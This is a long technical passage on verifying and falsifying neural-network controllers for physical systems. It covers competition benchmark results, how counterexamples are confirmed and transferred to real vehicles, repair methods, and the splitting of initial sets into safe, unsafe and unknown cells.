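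This narrow margin helps explain the disagreement over the single pendulum in the 2026 competition, where the initial set stops at 1.175. Three tools proved the controller safe with sample-and-hold control, but the controller fails when immrax models the control as continuous. The failing simulation starts from the upper corner of the initial set and has not dropped below 1 radian by 0.5 s. That corner is a counterexample only for the continuous loop, so it does not refute the other tools' proofs. An engineer could still take it as a warning that a small change in timing is enough to break the requirement.

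A counterexample also applies only to the specification it violates. JuliaReach's *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum* requires the double pendulum's four state variables to stay between −1 and 1.7, and the less robust controller violates this when all four start at 1.3. The 2026 competition's limits are wider, and two tools proved that its less robust controller keeps the pendulum within them.

### How three verification tools confirm violations

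CORA first simulates runs from random starting states. If a run violates the specification, CORA re-checks it by reachability analysis "as simulations are not sound", according to Sasaki and colleagues. CORA reports a violation only if this analysis confirms it, as it did for the double pendulum's more robust controller and the airplane benchmark.

JuliaReach's developers choose a starting state, often a corner of the initial set, and compute the enclosure directly. For the more robust controller, they set all four variables to their highest value, 1.3, and the enclosure left the permitted box within 18 control periods (0.36 s). For the airplane, they again set every variable to its highest value, and the sideways position left its permitted range within seven control periods.

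CROWN-Reach reports violations from its simulations, without guaranteed error bounds. On its own, such a result establishes only claim 1. However, CROWN-Reach's counterexample for the double pendulum starts from the same corner that JuliaReach used, so JuliaReach's enclosure confirms it. In the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, explicit formulas update the state in one-second steps, so an ordinary simulation has rounding error but no integration error.

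### Re-running the falsifiers' results

The competition's falsification category uses a weaker check on counterexamples. Participants submit their inputs, and an independent program simulates them again and recomputes the robustness. The organisers call this validation, but it has no guaranteed error bounds and mainly catches mistakes in the set-up.

Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of these checks in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*. They found a mistranscribed formula, a copying error and wrong time bounds in the checking program, which had made it reject correct results. One falsifier's results on an engine's fuel controller differed from the checker's by far more than the requirement's margin, and the organisers could not determine why. They note that this model's equations are stiff, meaning they mix very fast and slow changes, so small differences in the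 calculation can grow.

Because small numerical differences were common, the 2021 checker also accepted slightly positive robustness values if the tool had reported a violation. For the steam condenser, the tolerance was 0.05. The violations that Yaghoubi and Fainekos found were far smaller, so a confirmation within that tolerance could not show that the pressure had left its band, though a validated simulation could.

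#### Behaviour between sample points

FalCAuN samples each trajectory at separate moments to learn a finite-state approximation of the system, which it then searches for a violation. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 8 at some moment in the first 10 s, and the gap is 7 at seconds 0, 5 and 10 but rises to 9 at second 7. The samples show a violation, although the continuous trajectory satisfies the requirement. If a condition must always hold, a violation at a sampled moment is real, but the samples can miss one that occurs between them.

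FalCAuN's current version also tracks the highest and lowest values between sample points, which removes the problem for formulas without nested operators. One unconfirmed result in 2026 concerns a formula with three nested operators. The formula requires a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 to begin within 30 s after every moment in the first 65 s. FalCAuN placed its control points 5 s apart on this benchmark, and Khandait and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to behaviour that it misses between observed points.

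On one of the car requirements in 2021, the checker confirmed none of the 49 violations that FalCAuN reported. Ernst and colleagues still consider such near misses useful, because they can indicate that a design has too little margin.

#### Rounded inputs and unexplained results

In one mode of the fuel-control benchmark, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs in 2026 obeyed this limit, but some values were so close to it that they were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the results file, which stores a limited number of digits. The checker then rejected those inputs as invalid. Khandait and colleagues conclude that ARIsTEO and the checker both worked correctly. The file no longer contained the input that ARIsTEO had tested, so a counterexample has to be stored with enough digits to reproduce it.

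Khandait and colleagues give no such explanation for the unconfirmed ARIsTEO and ATheNA results on the magnet. They plan to examine the remaining discrepancies and look for bugs in the checker, so these results have not been refuted. For each of the magnet's three requirements, the checker confirmed violations found by other tools. The controller therefore does violate all three, and the doubt concerns only how often ARIsTEO and ATheNA succeeded.

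### From the model to the machine

Even a validated counterexample shows only that the controller fails in the mathematical model. The real machine may have more friction, a slower computer or noisier sensors. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated failures with a real car to measure how well they carry over.

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running a 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the test scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated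 this requirement.

The team then repeated seven simulated tests on a track in California, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two tests had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but were close to failures (M), and two had passed with only safe tests nearby (S).

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
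| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe, compared with one of the other 15 runs. In the first run of F1, the car hit the dummy. The simulated failures were a good guide to where the real car might fail, although 23 runs of seven tests are a small sample. The simulation did not predict the outcome of individual runs. F1 was safe twice on the track, and M3, which had a wide margin in simulation, produced a near miss.

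Some of the differences came from the track equipment, because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such effects from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual timings from four recorded runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The five repeats also differed from one another. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. In such a system, the same starting state and input can produce different trajectories, so one violating run shows only that a failure can happen.

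The team measured the differences with the Skorokhod metric, which is the largest deviation between two trajectories in position or timing. Two otherwise identical trajectories are 1 apart if they differ by 1 m at one point, or if one runs 1 s late. A proven upper bound on this distance would let engineers transfer guarantees from the simulation to the real car. The average distances between real and simulated trajectories were between 5 and 11, while F1 and F2 had violated the requirement in simulation by only 0.27 m and 0.59 m. These violations were too small to transfer to the real car by calculation, so the track runs were necessary.

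Engineers can also fit the model to the machine. A version of CORA (2025) can identify a model from data and establish reachset conformance, which means that the model's reachable sets contain the measured behaviour of the real system. Conformance helps more with proofs than with counterexamples. If the model includes everything the machine does, a proof that the model is safe also applies to the machine, but a violation in the model may come from behaviour that the machine doesn't have.

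Track tests are slow and expensive. About eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cheaper way to check failures that may come from artificial sensor data. An engineer describes the failure scenario in Scenic, and an algorithm finds matching scenes in a collection of labelled real recordings. The engineer then runs the system on those recordings to see whether it still fails.

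## Running the search before the proof

A falsifier and a sound verification tool can work as one procedure, which alternates quick searches with slower proof attempts on ever smaller pieces of the initial set:

1. Put the whole initial set on a list as a single cell.
2. Take a cell from the list and simulate trajectories from starting states inside it, up to a fixed search budget.
3. If a simulation violates the specification, repeat it as a validated simulation. A confirmed violation means that the controller is unsafe on the initial set. Stop if that was the only question. Otherwise set the cell aside as unsafe and return to step 2.
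4. If the search produced no confirmed violation, give the whole cell to the sound tool. If the tool proves it safe, mark it safe and return to step 2.
5. If the tool answers "unknown", split the cell, put the pieces on the list and return to step 2.
6. When the time runs out, mark every cell still on the list as unknown.

CORA ran steps 1 to 4 once for most of the 2026 benchmarks and split the initial set only where it had to. CROWN-Reach also has all the parts: a falsifier that samples starting states, a reachability analysis, and a routine that splits the initial set.

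### What the search passes to the proof

When the search confirms a counterexample in a cell, the proof tool can skip that cell, because no proof can succeed there. Otherwise, the tool would split the cell, prove some of the pieces, and keep splitting around the violation until time ran out.

The search can also give the verifier the starting states with the lowest positive robustness. An enclosure around a trajectory with a margin of 0.01 must be much tighter than one around a trajectory with a margin of 0.5. An engineer can therefore split the initial set more finely near the low-robustness states, or use shorter time steps there. If these hints are misleading, the proof takes longer but remains correct.

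The proof does not rely on the search's failure to find a violation. The sound tool encloses every trajectory from the cell, including those the falsifier has already simulated, so its answer "safe" would hold even if a bug had kept the falsifier from detecting any violation. An error in the equations of motion is more serious because both programs use the same model.

Engineers sometimes remove a small box around each counterexample from the initial set, then prove the rest safe. The proof doesn't cover the removed boxes, so engineers have to list them in the safety claim.

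### Results from the 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran the competing tools on the same hardware, so their times are roughly comparable. These are the results for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | Violation, 5.6 s | Violation, 1.2 s | Violation, 0.4 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown, 5.6 s | Safe, 67 s, 225 boxes | Safe, 825 s, 72 boxes |
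| Quadrotor | Safe, 33 s | Safe, 3,466 s, 1,024 boxes | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | No result listed | Unknown |

On the double pendulum, the tools showed a violation in seconds, while the successful proofs took 1 to 14 minutes. JuliaReach's proof took 40 minutes in 2025, before its developers rewrote the underlying software. But across the competition, the tools solved essentially the same problems in both years.

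No tool was best on every benchmark, and one valid proof is enough. An engineer with an unknown cell can therefore try another sound tool before splitting it further.

The docking benchmark remained unsolved. One spacecraft approaches another, and its speed must stay below a limit that shrinks with the distance s between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 s

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The initial set also leaves very little margin. At its closest corner, the spacecraft are 99 m apart and the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, while the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2% overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

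Training can make a controller much easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 s to verify a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but 2.3 s to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

All these networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the airplane's network has the most inputs, at 12. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification scales better than verification to realistic systems. For a much larger controller, the procedure may never complete any proofs after the search, so every cell without a counterexample would stay unknown.

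### When searching first saves time

Let c_f be the cost of the search, c_v the cost of the proof attempt, p the probability that the controller is unsafe on the initial set, and d the probability that the search finds a violation if there is one. Attempting the proof immediately costs c_v. Searching first always costs c_f, and the proof attempt follows unless the search has succeeded, which happens with probability p·d. The expected cost is then

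c_f + (1 − p·d) c_v

This is less than c_v exactly when

c_f < p·d·c_v

The search saves time only when the controller is unsafe, so c_v should be the time the tool would waste on an unsafe controller. A tool that keeps splitting would use its entire time limit. The formula also leaves out the value of the counterexample, which shows engineers what to fix.

The competition results don't include a time for a failed proof attempt on the more robust pendulum controller, but the proof time for the less robust one gives a rough estimate. For JuliaReach, c_f is 0.394 s and c_v is 824.7 s, so searching first saves time if p·d exceeds 0.05%, or one in 2,093. For CROWN-Reach, c_f is 1.177 s and c_v is 67.3 s, so the threshold is 1.7%, or one in 57.

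These search times are probably optimistic. Both tools started from the top corner of the initial set, and a falsifier without this hint might need many more simulations. If the search took 100 times as long, JuliaReach's threshold would rise to 4.8%. For CROWN-Reach, the search would take longer than the proof, so it could never save time.

CORA confirmed violations in seven of its 23 competition problems, or 30%. If p·d were also 30% for a new controller, it would be worth searching for up to 251 s before running JuliaReach's pendulum proof, or up to 20 s before running CROWN-Reach's. The 30% is only a rough guide, because five of the seven violations come from variants of one aircraft benchmark and the organisers did not choose the problems at random.

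Some proofs are so quick that there is no reason to search for failures first. JuliaReach, for example, proved one controller correct in 0.115 s on a benchmark with a weight rotating inside a cart.

The same reasoning shows when to stop searching. Suppose that p is 30%, each simulation takes 0.01 s, and one simulation in 1,000 finds a violation if the controller is unsafe. After N simulations without a violation, the probability that the controller is unsafe has fallen to

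p_N = 0.3 × 0.999^N / (0.3 × 0.999^N + 0.7)

Another simulation is worthwhile while 0.01 s is less than p_N × 0.001 × 825 s, or p_N exceeds 1.2%. This holds for about 3,550 simulations, which take 36 s. By then, the search would have had a 97% chance of finding a violation if one existed. In practice, engineers don't know the success rate (here one in 1,000) beforehand and have to guess it from similar controllers.

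After a split, the inequality applies to each cell separately. JuliaReach averaged 11.5 s per box on the double pendulum, so a one-second search in each box would need a p·d of at least 9% to save time. CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 s per box, so a one-second search could not save time. It makes sense to search the whole initial set thoroughly once, and the small cells briefly or not at all.

### Using reachability to guide the search

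Running reachability analysis before the search is better when the analysis is fast and the search is slow. If the analysis takes time c_r and rules out a fraction r of a search that would take time C, it saves time when c_r < r·C.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this order to hand-written control code. It uses neural networks to model the plant and the specification, while the controller is an ordinary program with if-then branches. A program with four branches can follow any of 4¹⁰, or about a million, branch sequences over ten control steps. Searching each sequence separately would take a falsifier far too long.

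RampoNN first computes the range of control signals that each branch can produce. It then builds a tree of branch sequences and computes guaranteed bounds on the robustness of all trajectories that follow a given sequence:

- If the lower bound is above zero, every such trajectory is safe, and RampoNN discards the sequence with all its continuations.
- If the upper bound is below zero, every such trajectory violates the specification.
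- If the bounds lie on either side of zero, RampoNN extends the sequence by another step. At the full length, it passes the sequences that are still undecided to the falsifier S-TaLiRo.

Discarding a sequence is justified only if the plant network is accurate enough. Tsujio and colleagues assume a known limit on its error and enlarge the reachable sets accordingly.

The bounds also have to be tight, because loose bounds rule out hardly any sequences. To tighten them, RampoNN uses networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, since the coefficients of such a polynomial directly bound its values. For the smallest networks in a water-tank example, the computed set was 88% larger than the range seen in ten million samples. With ordinary ReLU networks, which are built from straight-line pieces, it was 324% larger.

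Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on the water tank and on a car engine, with a limit of three hours per run. RampoNN found violations up to 98.27% faster than the other methods. S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time before finding any violation deep in the tree, and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks found none at all.

They also used RampoNN to debug the engine's control code. The first version computed the throttle from a single formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. The developer added a branch for speeds above 80 mph, which removed the violation but introduced a new one at the switch between the two formulas. RampoNN found this one in about a minute. It found no violation in the third version after 17 minutes. For the sequences that its bounds left undecided, this result relies on S-TaLiRo's search and is not a proof.

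### Retraining after a counterexample

Engineers can't fix a neural network by correcting a single line, so they usually add the failures to the training data, for instance from VerifAI's tables, and train it again. Retraining adjusts weights that affect the output everywhere, so the new controller may behave differently even from starting states that a tool had proved safe. The old proofs no longer apply, and the tool has to repeat them all.

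*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies a repair loop that retrains the network to satisfy the specification at every counterexample found so far, then looks for a new one. The loop runs a falsifier first and calls a verifier only when the falsifier finds no more counterexamples. It ends when the verifier proves that none remain. The networks in the paper are not connected to a plant, so the results may not carry over to closed loops.

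The benefit depended on the falsifier and the network. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, BIM, a falsifier based on gradient descent, was about ten times faster than the verifier and considerably shortened the repairs. On ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, BIM generally found no counterexamples, so d in the cost inequality was close to zero and even a very fast search could not save time. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was useful on the aircraft networks but slowed the repairs of the digit network.

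A repair loop also benefits from severe counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight θ and returns θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1. The output can't be negative for any input, so θ must be at least 1. Training keeps θ as close to zero as the known counterexamples allow.

Suppose the search always returns the worst violation. Starting with θ = 0, it finds x = 1. Training raises θ to 1, and the repair is finished. Now suppose the search may return any violation, and it returns x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, the Nth being 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample. θ approaches 1/2 but never reaches 1, so the loop runs forever.

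Boetius and colleagues did not see such endless loops in their experiments. On the larger networks, stopping the verifier at the first counterexample usually made repair faster than searching for the worst one, even though repair often took more rounds. They leave open whether repair using the worst counterexamples always ends for neural networks with a bounded set of inputs.

### Patching the controller instead

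In a closed loop, the action to correct may come long before the violation. A car about to hit an obstacle may already be braking as hard as it can, and the mistake was to start braking too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which finds such earlier mistakes and corrects them without retraining.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take the same action everywhere in a box. Kresse and colleagues use trained controllers of this kind that run as digital circuits. Reachability analysis is easier for these controllers because the action in each cell is known exactly.

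The method proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable set one control step at a time until part of it could enter the unsafe set.
2. For that part, look for other actions that would keep it safe.
3. If there are none, go back one control step and look for actions there that stay safe for one step longer. Repeat until a safe continuation turns up.
4. Choose one action for each policy cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, while staying close to the original controller.
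5. Resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If π₀ is the original controller, the repaired one is

π(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

where the sum runs over the patched policy cells q, Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in q and 0 otherwise. Everywhere else, the controller is unchanged. An earlier proof therefore remains valid if its enclosures never touch a patched policy cell.

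Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as safe is safe in the model, and that the method always stops, though possibly with the result "unknown". If a suitable repair exists among the actions the method tries, and the enclosures are tight enough to prove it safe, ReachECO will find one.

#### Keeping a distance from the car ahead

In the first benchmark, a car must not hit another car that drives ahead at constant speed. Each of the five original controllers caused collisions in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. It then proved that, from about 96% of the states in the tested range where braking can still prevent a collision, the repaired controllers never cause one, with no time limit. The model's brakes are unrealistically strong, at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

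The table compares ReachECO with retraining. Some methods received a formula for the states in which a collision is already unavoidable, and others received only a definition of a collision.

| Method | Received the formula | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining the same kind of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
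| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only new action | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network on robustness | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

Retraining made the controllers safe, but it also changed their actions in many states that had needed no repair. Fine-tuning on robustness never removed all the collisions, even in simulation.

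Without the formula, ReachECO can learn during the repair which states make failure unavoidable. When the cars started at most 30 m apart and the method could choose among 11 actions, this learning reduced the average time from 163 s to 29 s.

#### Spacecraft docking

The second benchmark uses the competition's docking problem with a larger initial set. It follows the spacecraft until it docks, which takes more than 850 control steps instead of 40. ReachECO produced proofs for three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five policy cells. The third had violated the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its policy cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

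These proofs do not cover the competition's own docking problem, because its controller is an ordinary neural network that ReachECO cannot handle. Kresse and colleagues simulated that controller 1,000 times from their initial set and saw no violation.

#### Steering around obstacles

In the third benchmark, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the reachability analysis could not rule out a collision after three control steps. ReachECO changed 39 policy cells and proved the new controller safe, all within 42 s.

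The simulated runs had almost never entered some of the patched policy cells. The original controller may have had rare failures there, or the enclosures may have been too loose, in which case there was nothing to repair. ReachECO treats both cases alike because it acts on a failed proof without requiring a confirmed counterexample. A falsifier aimed at trajectories through those cells could have shown that a failure was real.

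ReachECO becomes slow when it has to go back many steps. Kresse and colleagues have tested it only on systems with two to four state variables, and they had to write separate enclosure formulas for each benchmark.

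## Dividing the starting states into safe, unsafe and unknown cells

When the searches and proof attempts stop, every cell of the initial set has a label, and the labelled cells form a map of the starting states. The labels make different kinds of claim about a cell C:

| Label | What the engineers have established |
|---|---|
| Safe | A proof that, for every x in C, the trajectory from x satisfies the specification |
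| Unsafe | A confirmed counterexample for at least one x in C |
| Wholly unsafe | A proof that, for every x in C, the trajectory from x violates the specification |
| Unknown | None of these |

A counterexample proves that one starting state fails. The cell containing that state therefore can't be labeled "safe", but the rest of the cell may be safe. To prove that every state in a cell is unsafe, a tool has to analyze them all at once, as it does for a safety proof. It can use robustness bounds like those that Tsujio and colleagues compute for branch sequences. If the upper bound over the whole cell is below zero, every state in the cell is unsafe.

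This three-way sorting is older than neural controllers. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (2022) traces it to SIVIA, an algorithm that Jaulin and Walter published in 1993. SIVIA labels each box feasible, infeasible or indeterminate, halves the indeterminate boxes, and repeats until they reach a preset width.

### A controller with one neuron

In one example, the plant is x′ = 2x + u, where x′ is the state one step later, and the controller is a single neuron, u = −1.5 max(0, x). The starting states range from −0.5 to 0.5. A trajectory violates the specification if x falls to −0.9 or below within two steps.

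This loop can be solved by hand. If x is positive, the next state is 2x − 1.5x = x/2, so the trajectory shrinks towards zero and is safe. If x is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the state doubles at each step, reaching 4x after two steps. The unsafe starting states are therefore exactly those with x ≤ −0.225, which make up 27.5% of the initial set.

Now suppose that a tool has to find this out with interval arithmetic, which stores only the range of each quantity. If x lies between a and b, the tool encloses the next state between 2a − 1.5 max(0, b) and 2b − 1.5 max(0, a). With four cells of width 0.25, it computes:

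| Cell | After one step | After two steps | Tool's result | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.25] | [−1, −0.5] | [−2, −1] | Wholly unsafe | All states fail |
| [−0.25, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | [−1, 0] | No proof | The lowest 10% fails |
| [0, 0.25] | [−0.375, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1] | No proof | All states are safe |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0.625] | [−1.4375, 1.25] | No proof | All states are safe |

The two positive cells are safe, but the tool cannot prove this because it does not keep track of the relationship between x and u, as in the earlier halving loop.

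The cell [−0.25, 0] contains both safe and failing states. A simulation from −0.24 gives −0.48 and then −0.96, which is a counterexample, so the cell is unsafe even though 90% of it is safe. A falsifier that draws ten starting states uniformly from the cell misses the failing tenth with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the cell would then be labeled "unknown". It takes 29 draws to bring this probability below 5%.

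With eight cells of width 0.125, the same tool does much better:

| Cell | After two steps | Tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.375] | [−2, −1.5] | Wholly unsafe |
| [−0.375, −0.25] | [−1.5, −1] | Wholly unsafe |
| [−0.25, −0.125] | [−1, −0.5] | No proof |
| [−0.125, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | Safe |
| [0, 0.125] | [−0.75, 0.5] | Safe |
| [0.125, 0.25] | [−0.71875, 0.625] | Safe |
| [0.25, 0.375] | [−0.6875, 0.75] | Safe |
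| [0.375, 0.5] | [−0.65625, 0.875] | Safe |

The first step doesn't bring any of the five safe cells near −0.9 either. Only one cell is still mixed, and 20% of it fails.

### What "unknown" depends on

The label "unknown" describes the tool and its budget, not the system. In the example, the positive cells went from unknown to safe although the controller stayed the same. A tool that tracked how u depends on x would not have needed the smaller cells, because it would compute x′ = x/2 for positive x and enclose the cell [0, 0.25] in [0, 0.0625] after two steps.

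Full-size tools differ in the same way. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared several on discrete-time versions of the ARCH competition's benchmarks. On a benchmark for controlling the orientation of a rigid body, CORA was inconclusive and CROWN-Reach completed the proof in 2.4 s. On one for steering a simple car model, CROWN-Reach was inconclusive and CORA completed the proof in 13.3 s. Akinwande and colleagues' own tool, CLIPPER, resolved 1,116 of the 3,868 cells that earlier researchers had left unknown in a 10,000-cell map of an emergency braking system.

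Some publications use the word "unsafe" for cells that are merely unproved. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018), which studies a robot that steers by laser scanner, marks a cell as unsafe if a chain of possible moves between cells leads to an obstacle. Each move needs only one suitable state in its cell, so there may be no single trajectory that makes all the moves. The "unsafe" cells therefore include every cell the method could not prove safe. Clavière and colleagues colour the unproved cells of their aircraft map red, which a reader could mistake for collisions. The verifier in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) avoids the problem by returning only "SAFE" or "UNCERTAIN".

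### Choosing which cell to split

The order of the splits matters when time is limited. In the four-cell map, splitting the two positive cells raises the proved share of the initial set from 0% to 50%, while splitting the mixed cell adds only 12.5 percentage points. These gains are unknown before the splits, but a few simulations help predict them. If one corner of a cell violates the specification and another satisfies it, the cell is mixed, and the tool should split it without attempting a proof.

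Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) use a similar shortcut in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They want cells in which the network always gives the same action, but calling the verifier takes a lot of computation. Their "informed split" therefore evaluates the network at the cell's corners first. If the corners give different actions, the program splits the cell immediately and uses the corner results to choose which dimensions to cut. If all the corners give the same action, the program still has to call the verifier, because the action may change inside the cell. The number of corners doubles with every dimension, from four in two dimensions to 4,096 in twelve.

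Another rule is to process the largest cell first. *BernBRS* (2026) describes a verifier that keeps its unresolved regions in a queue ordered by estimated volume and processes a batch of the largest ones in parallel. When it stops, it makes a final attempt to classify the regions left in the queue. This order suits an engineer who wants to reduce the unknown volume quickly, but it can waste time on a large mixed cell when several smaller cells are nearly provable.

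### Choosing where to cut

Clavière and colleagues cut each unproved cell in half along three dimensions at once, which produces eight pieces. Cutting along only one dimension produces two, so the tool has fewer new cells to analyze, but it has to choose the dimension well.

The simplest way to split a cell is to halve its longest side. This rule ignores how strongly the system depends on each variable, and its result changes with the units unless the engineer rescales the sides. Akinwande and colleagues describe an alternative from neural network verification, which estimates how much each cut would improve the bound. Suppose a cell has sides of 0.4 and 0.1, and the lower bound on the robustness changes by 1 per unit along the long side and by 10 per unit along the short side. The bound varies by 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 across the cell. Halving the long side, as the simplest rule would, reduces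 this to 1.2, while halving the short side reduces it to 0.9.

CLIPPER can also cut the enclosure at a later time step instead of cutting the starting cell. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces either way, this made the final enclosures 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the initial set, but the computation took 25% and 15% longer. These later pieces do not appear on the map, but the tool has to verify all of them before it can label the starting cell safe.

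### When to stop

Common stopping rules are a minimum cell width, a maximum number of splits, and a limit on time or memory. SIVIA uses a minimum width, while Clavière and colleagues allow two rounds of splitting. Sensor accuracy sets a practical lower limit on cell width. If a car's sensors measure its position only to within a metre, they can't distinguish between two neighbouring one-centimetre cells.

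A cell that is entirely safe or entirely unsafe needs no more splitting. A cell labelled unsafe because of one counterexample needs more splitting only if the engineer wants to know how much of it fails, rather than just whether the controller can fail.

#### Cells on the boundary

Some cells always leave a mixed cell, containing both safe and failing states, however often the tool splits them. In the one-neuron example, the boundary between safe and failing states is at −0.225. Repeated halving never cuts exactly there, so one cell always has the boundary in its interior. After five halvings of the mixed cell in the four-cell map, the remaining mixed cell runs from −0.2265625 to −0.21875 and covers 0.8% of the initial set. Even a cut at exactly −0.225 would leave a mixed cell, because [−0.225, 0] would include the failing state −0.225.

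In any system, if the boundary between safe and failing states passes through the interior of a cell, the cell contains both kinds of state, however small it is. A sound tool therefore can't prove that all its states are safe or that all of them fail. The cell is labeled unsafe if a counterexample has been found in it, and unknown otherwise. Splitting such cells only reduces the total volume of the cells that the boundary crosses.

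Cells close to the boundary but entirely on one side of it are also hard to classify, because their margins are small. Repeated splitting eventually classifies them if the error of the enclosures shrinks along with the cells. *Stabilization with Closed-loop DOA Enlargement* (2019) cites a convergence result for SIVIA showing that, under a continuity condition, the boxes inside the target set fill it completely as the minimum width goes to zero.

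Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, prove a more precise result for a related problem. Their maps show from which states some permitted sequence of control actions can reach a target safely, so they do not describe one fixed controller. The value V(x) measures the best robustness that any control can achieve from x, with later steps discounted by a factor γ at each step. Let ε be half the width of a cell, and let L be the maximum rate at which the distances to the target and the obstacle can change with the state. Under certain conditions on the system, every state in an unclassified cell satisfies

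|V(x)| ≤ 2Lε / (1 − γ)

plus a small term for unfinished iterations. As the cells shrink, the unclassified ones therefore have values ever closer to zero. This can be slow. With L = √2 and γ = 0.96, as in their example of a simple car, the right-hand side is about 71ε. To guarantee values within 0.1 of zero, ε would have to be 0.0014, and a uniform grid over the car's three-dimensional state space would need about ten billion cells. The guarantee is a worst case, and actual maps can be much better.

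### How the number of cells grows

A uniform grid with k pieces along each of n dimensions has kⁿ cells. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that if the number of pieces differs between dimensions, the total is the product of those numbers. Ten pieces per dimension would give the double pendulum 10,000 cells. At JuliaReach's average of 11.5 s per box, these cells would take 32 hours, compared with 14 minutes for the 72 boxes that its developers used.

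Only dimensions in which the starting states vary count towards n. The competition's airplane has 12 state variables, but six always start at zero. Dividing each of the other six into ten pieces gives a million cells instead of a trillion.

Splitting only the unresolved cells helps, but less than one might hope. The boundary between safe and failing states usually has one dimension fewer than the initial set, so a grid of kⁿ cells has roughly kⁿ⁻¹ cells on the boundary. With a flat boundary across a cube, reducing the unresolved share to 1% takes k = 100:

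| Dimensions | Cells in a uniform grid | Cells on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 10 billion |

Halving the cell width halves the unresolved volume but multiplies the number of boundary cells by 2ⁿ⁻¹ in n dimensions, which is 8 in four dimensions and 32 in six. Loose enclosures leave a thicker band of unresolved cells.

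Tabbara and colleagues split every unclassified cell along its longest side in each round. They ran the method on a laptop with 18 GB of memory:

| System | Dimensions | Volume classified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Car with steering and speed | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

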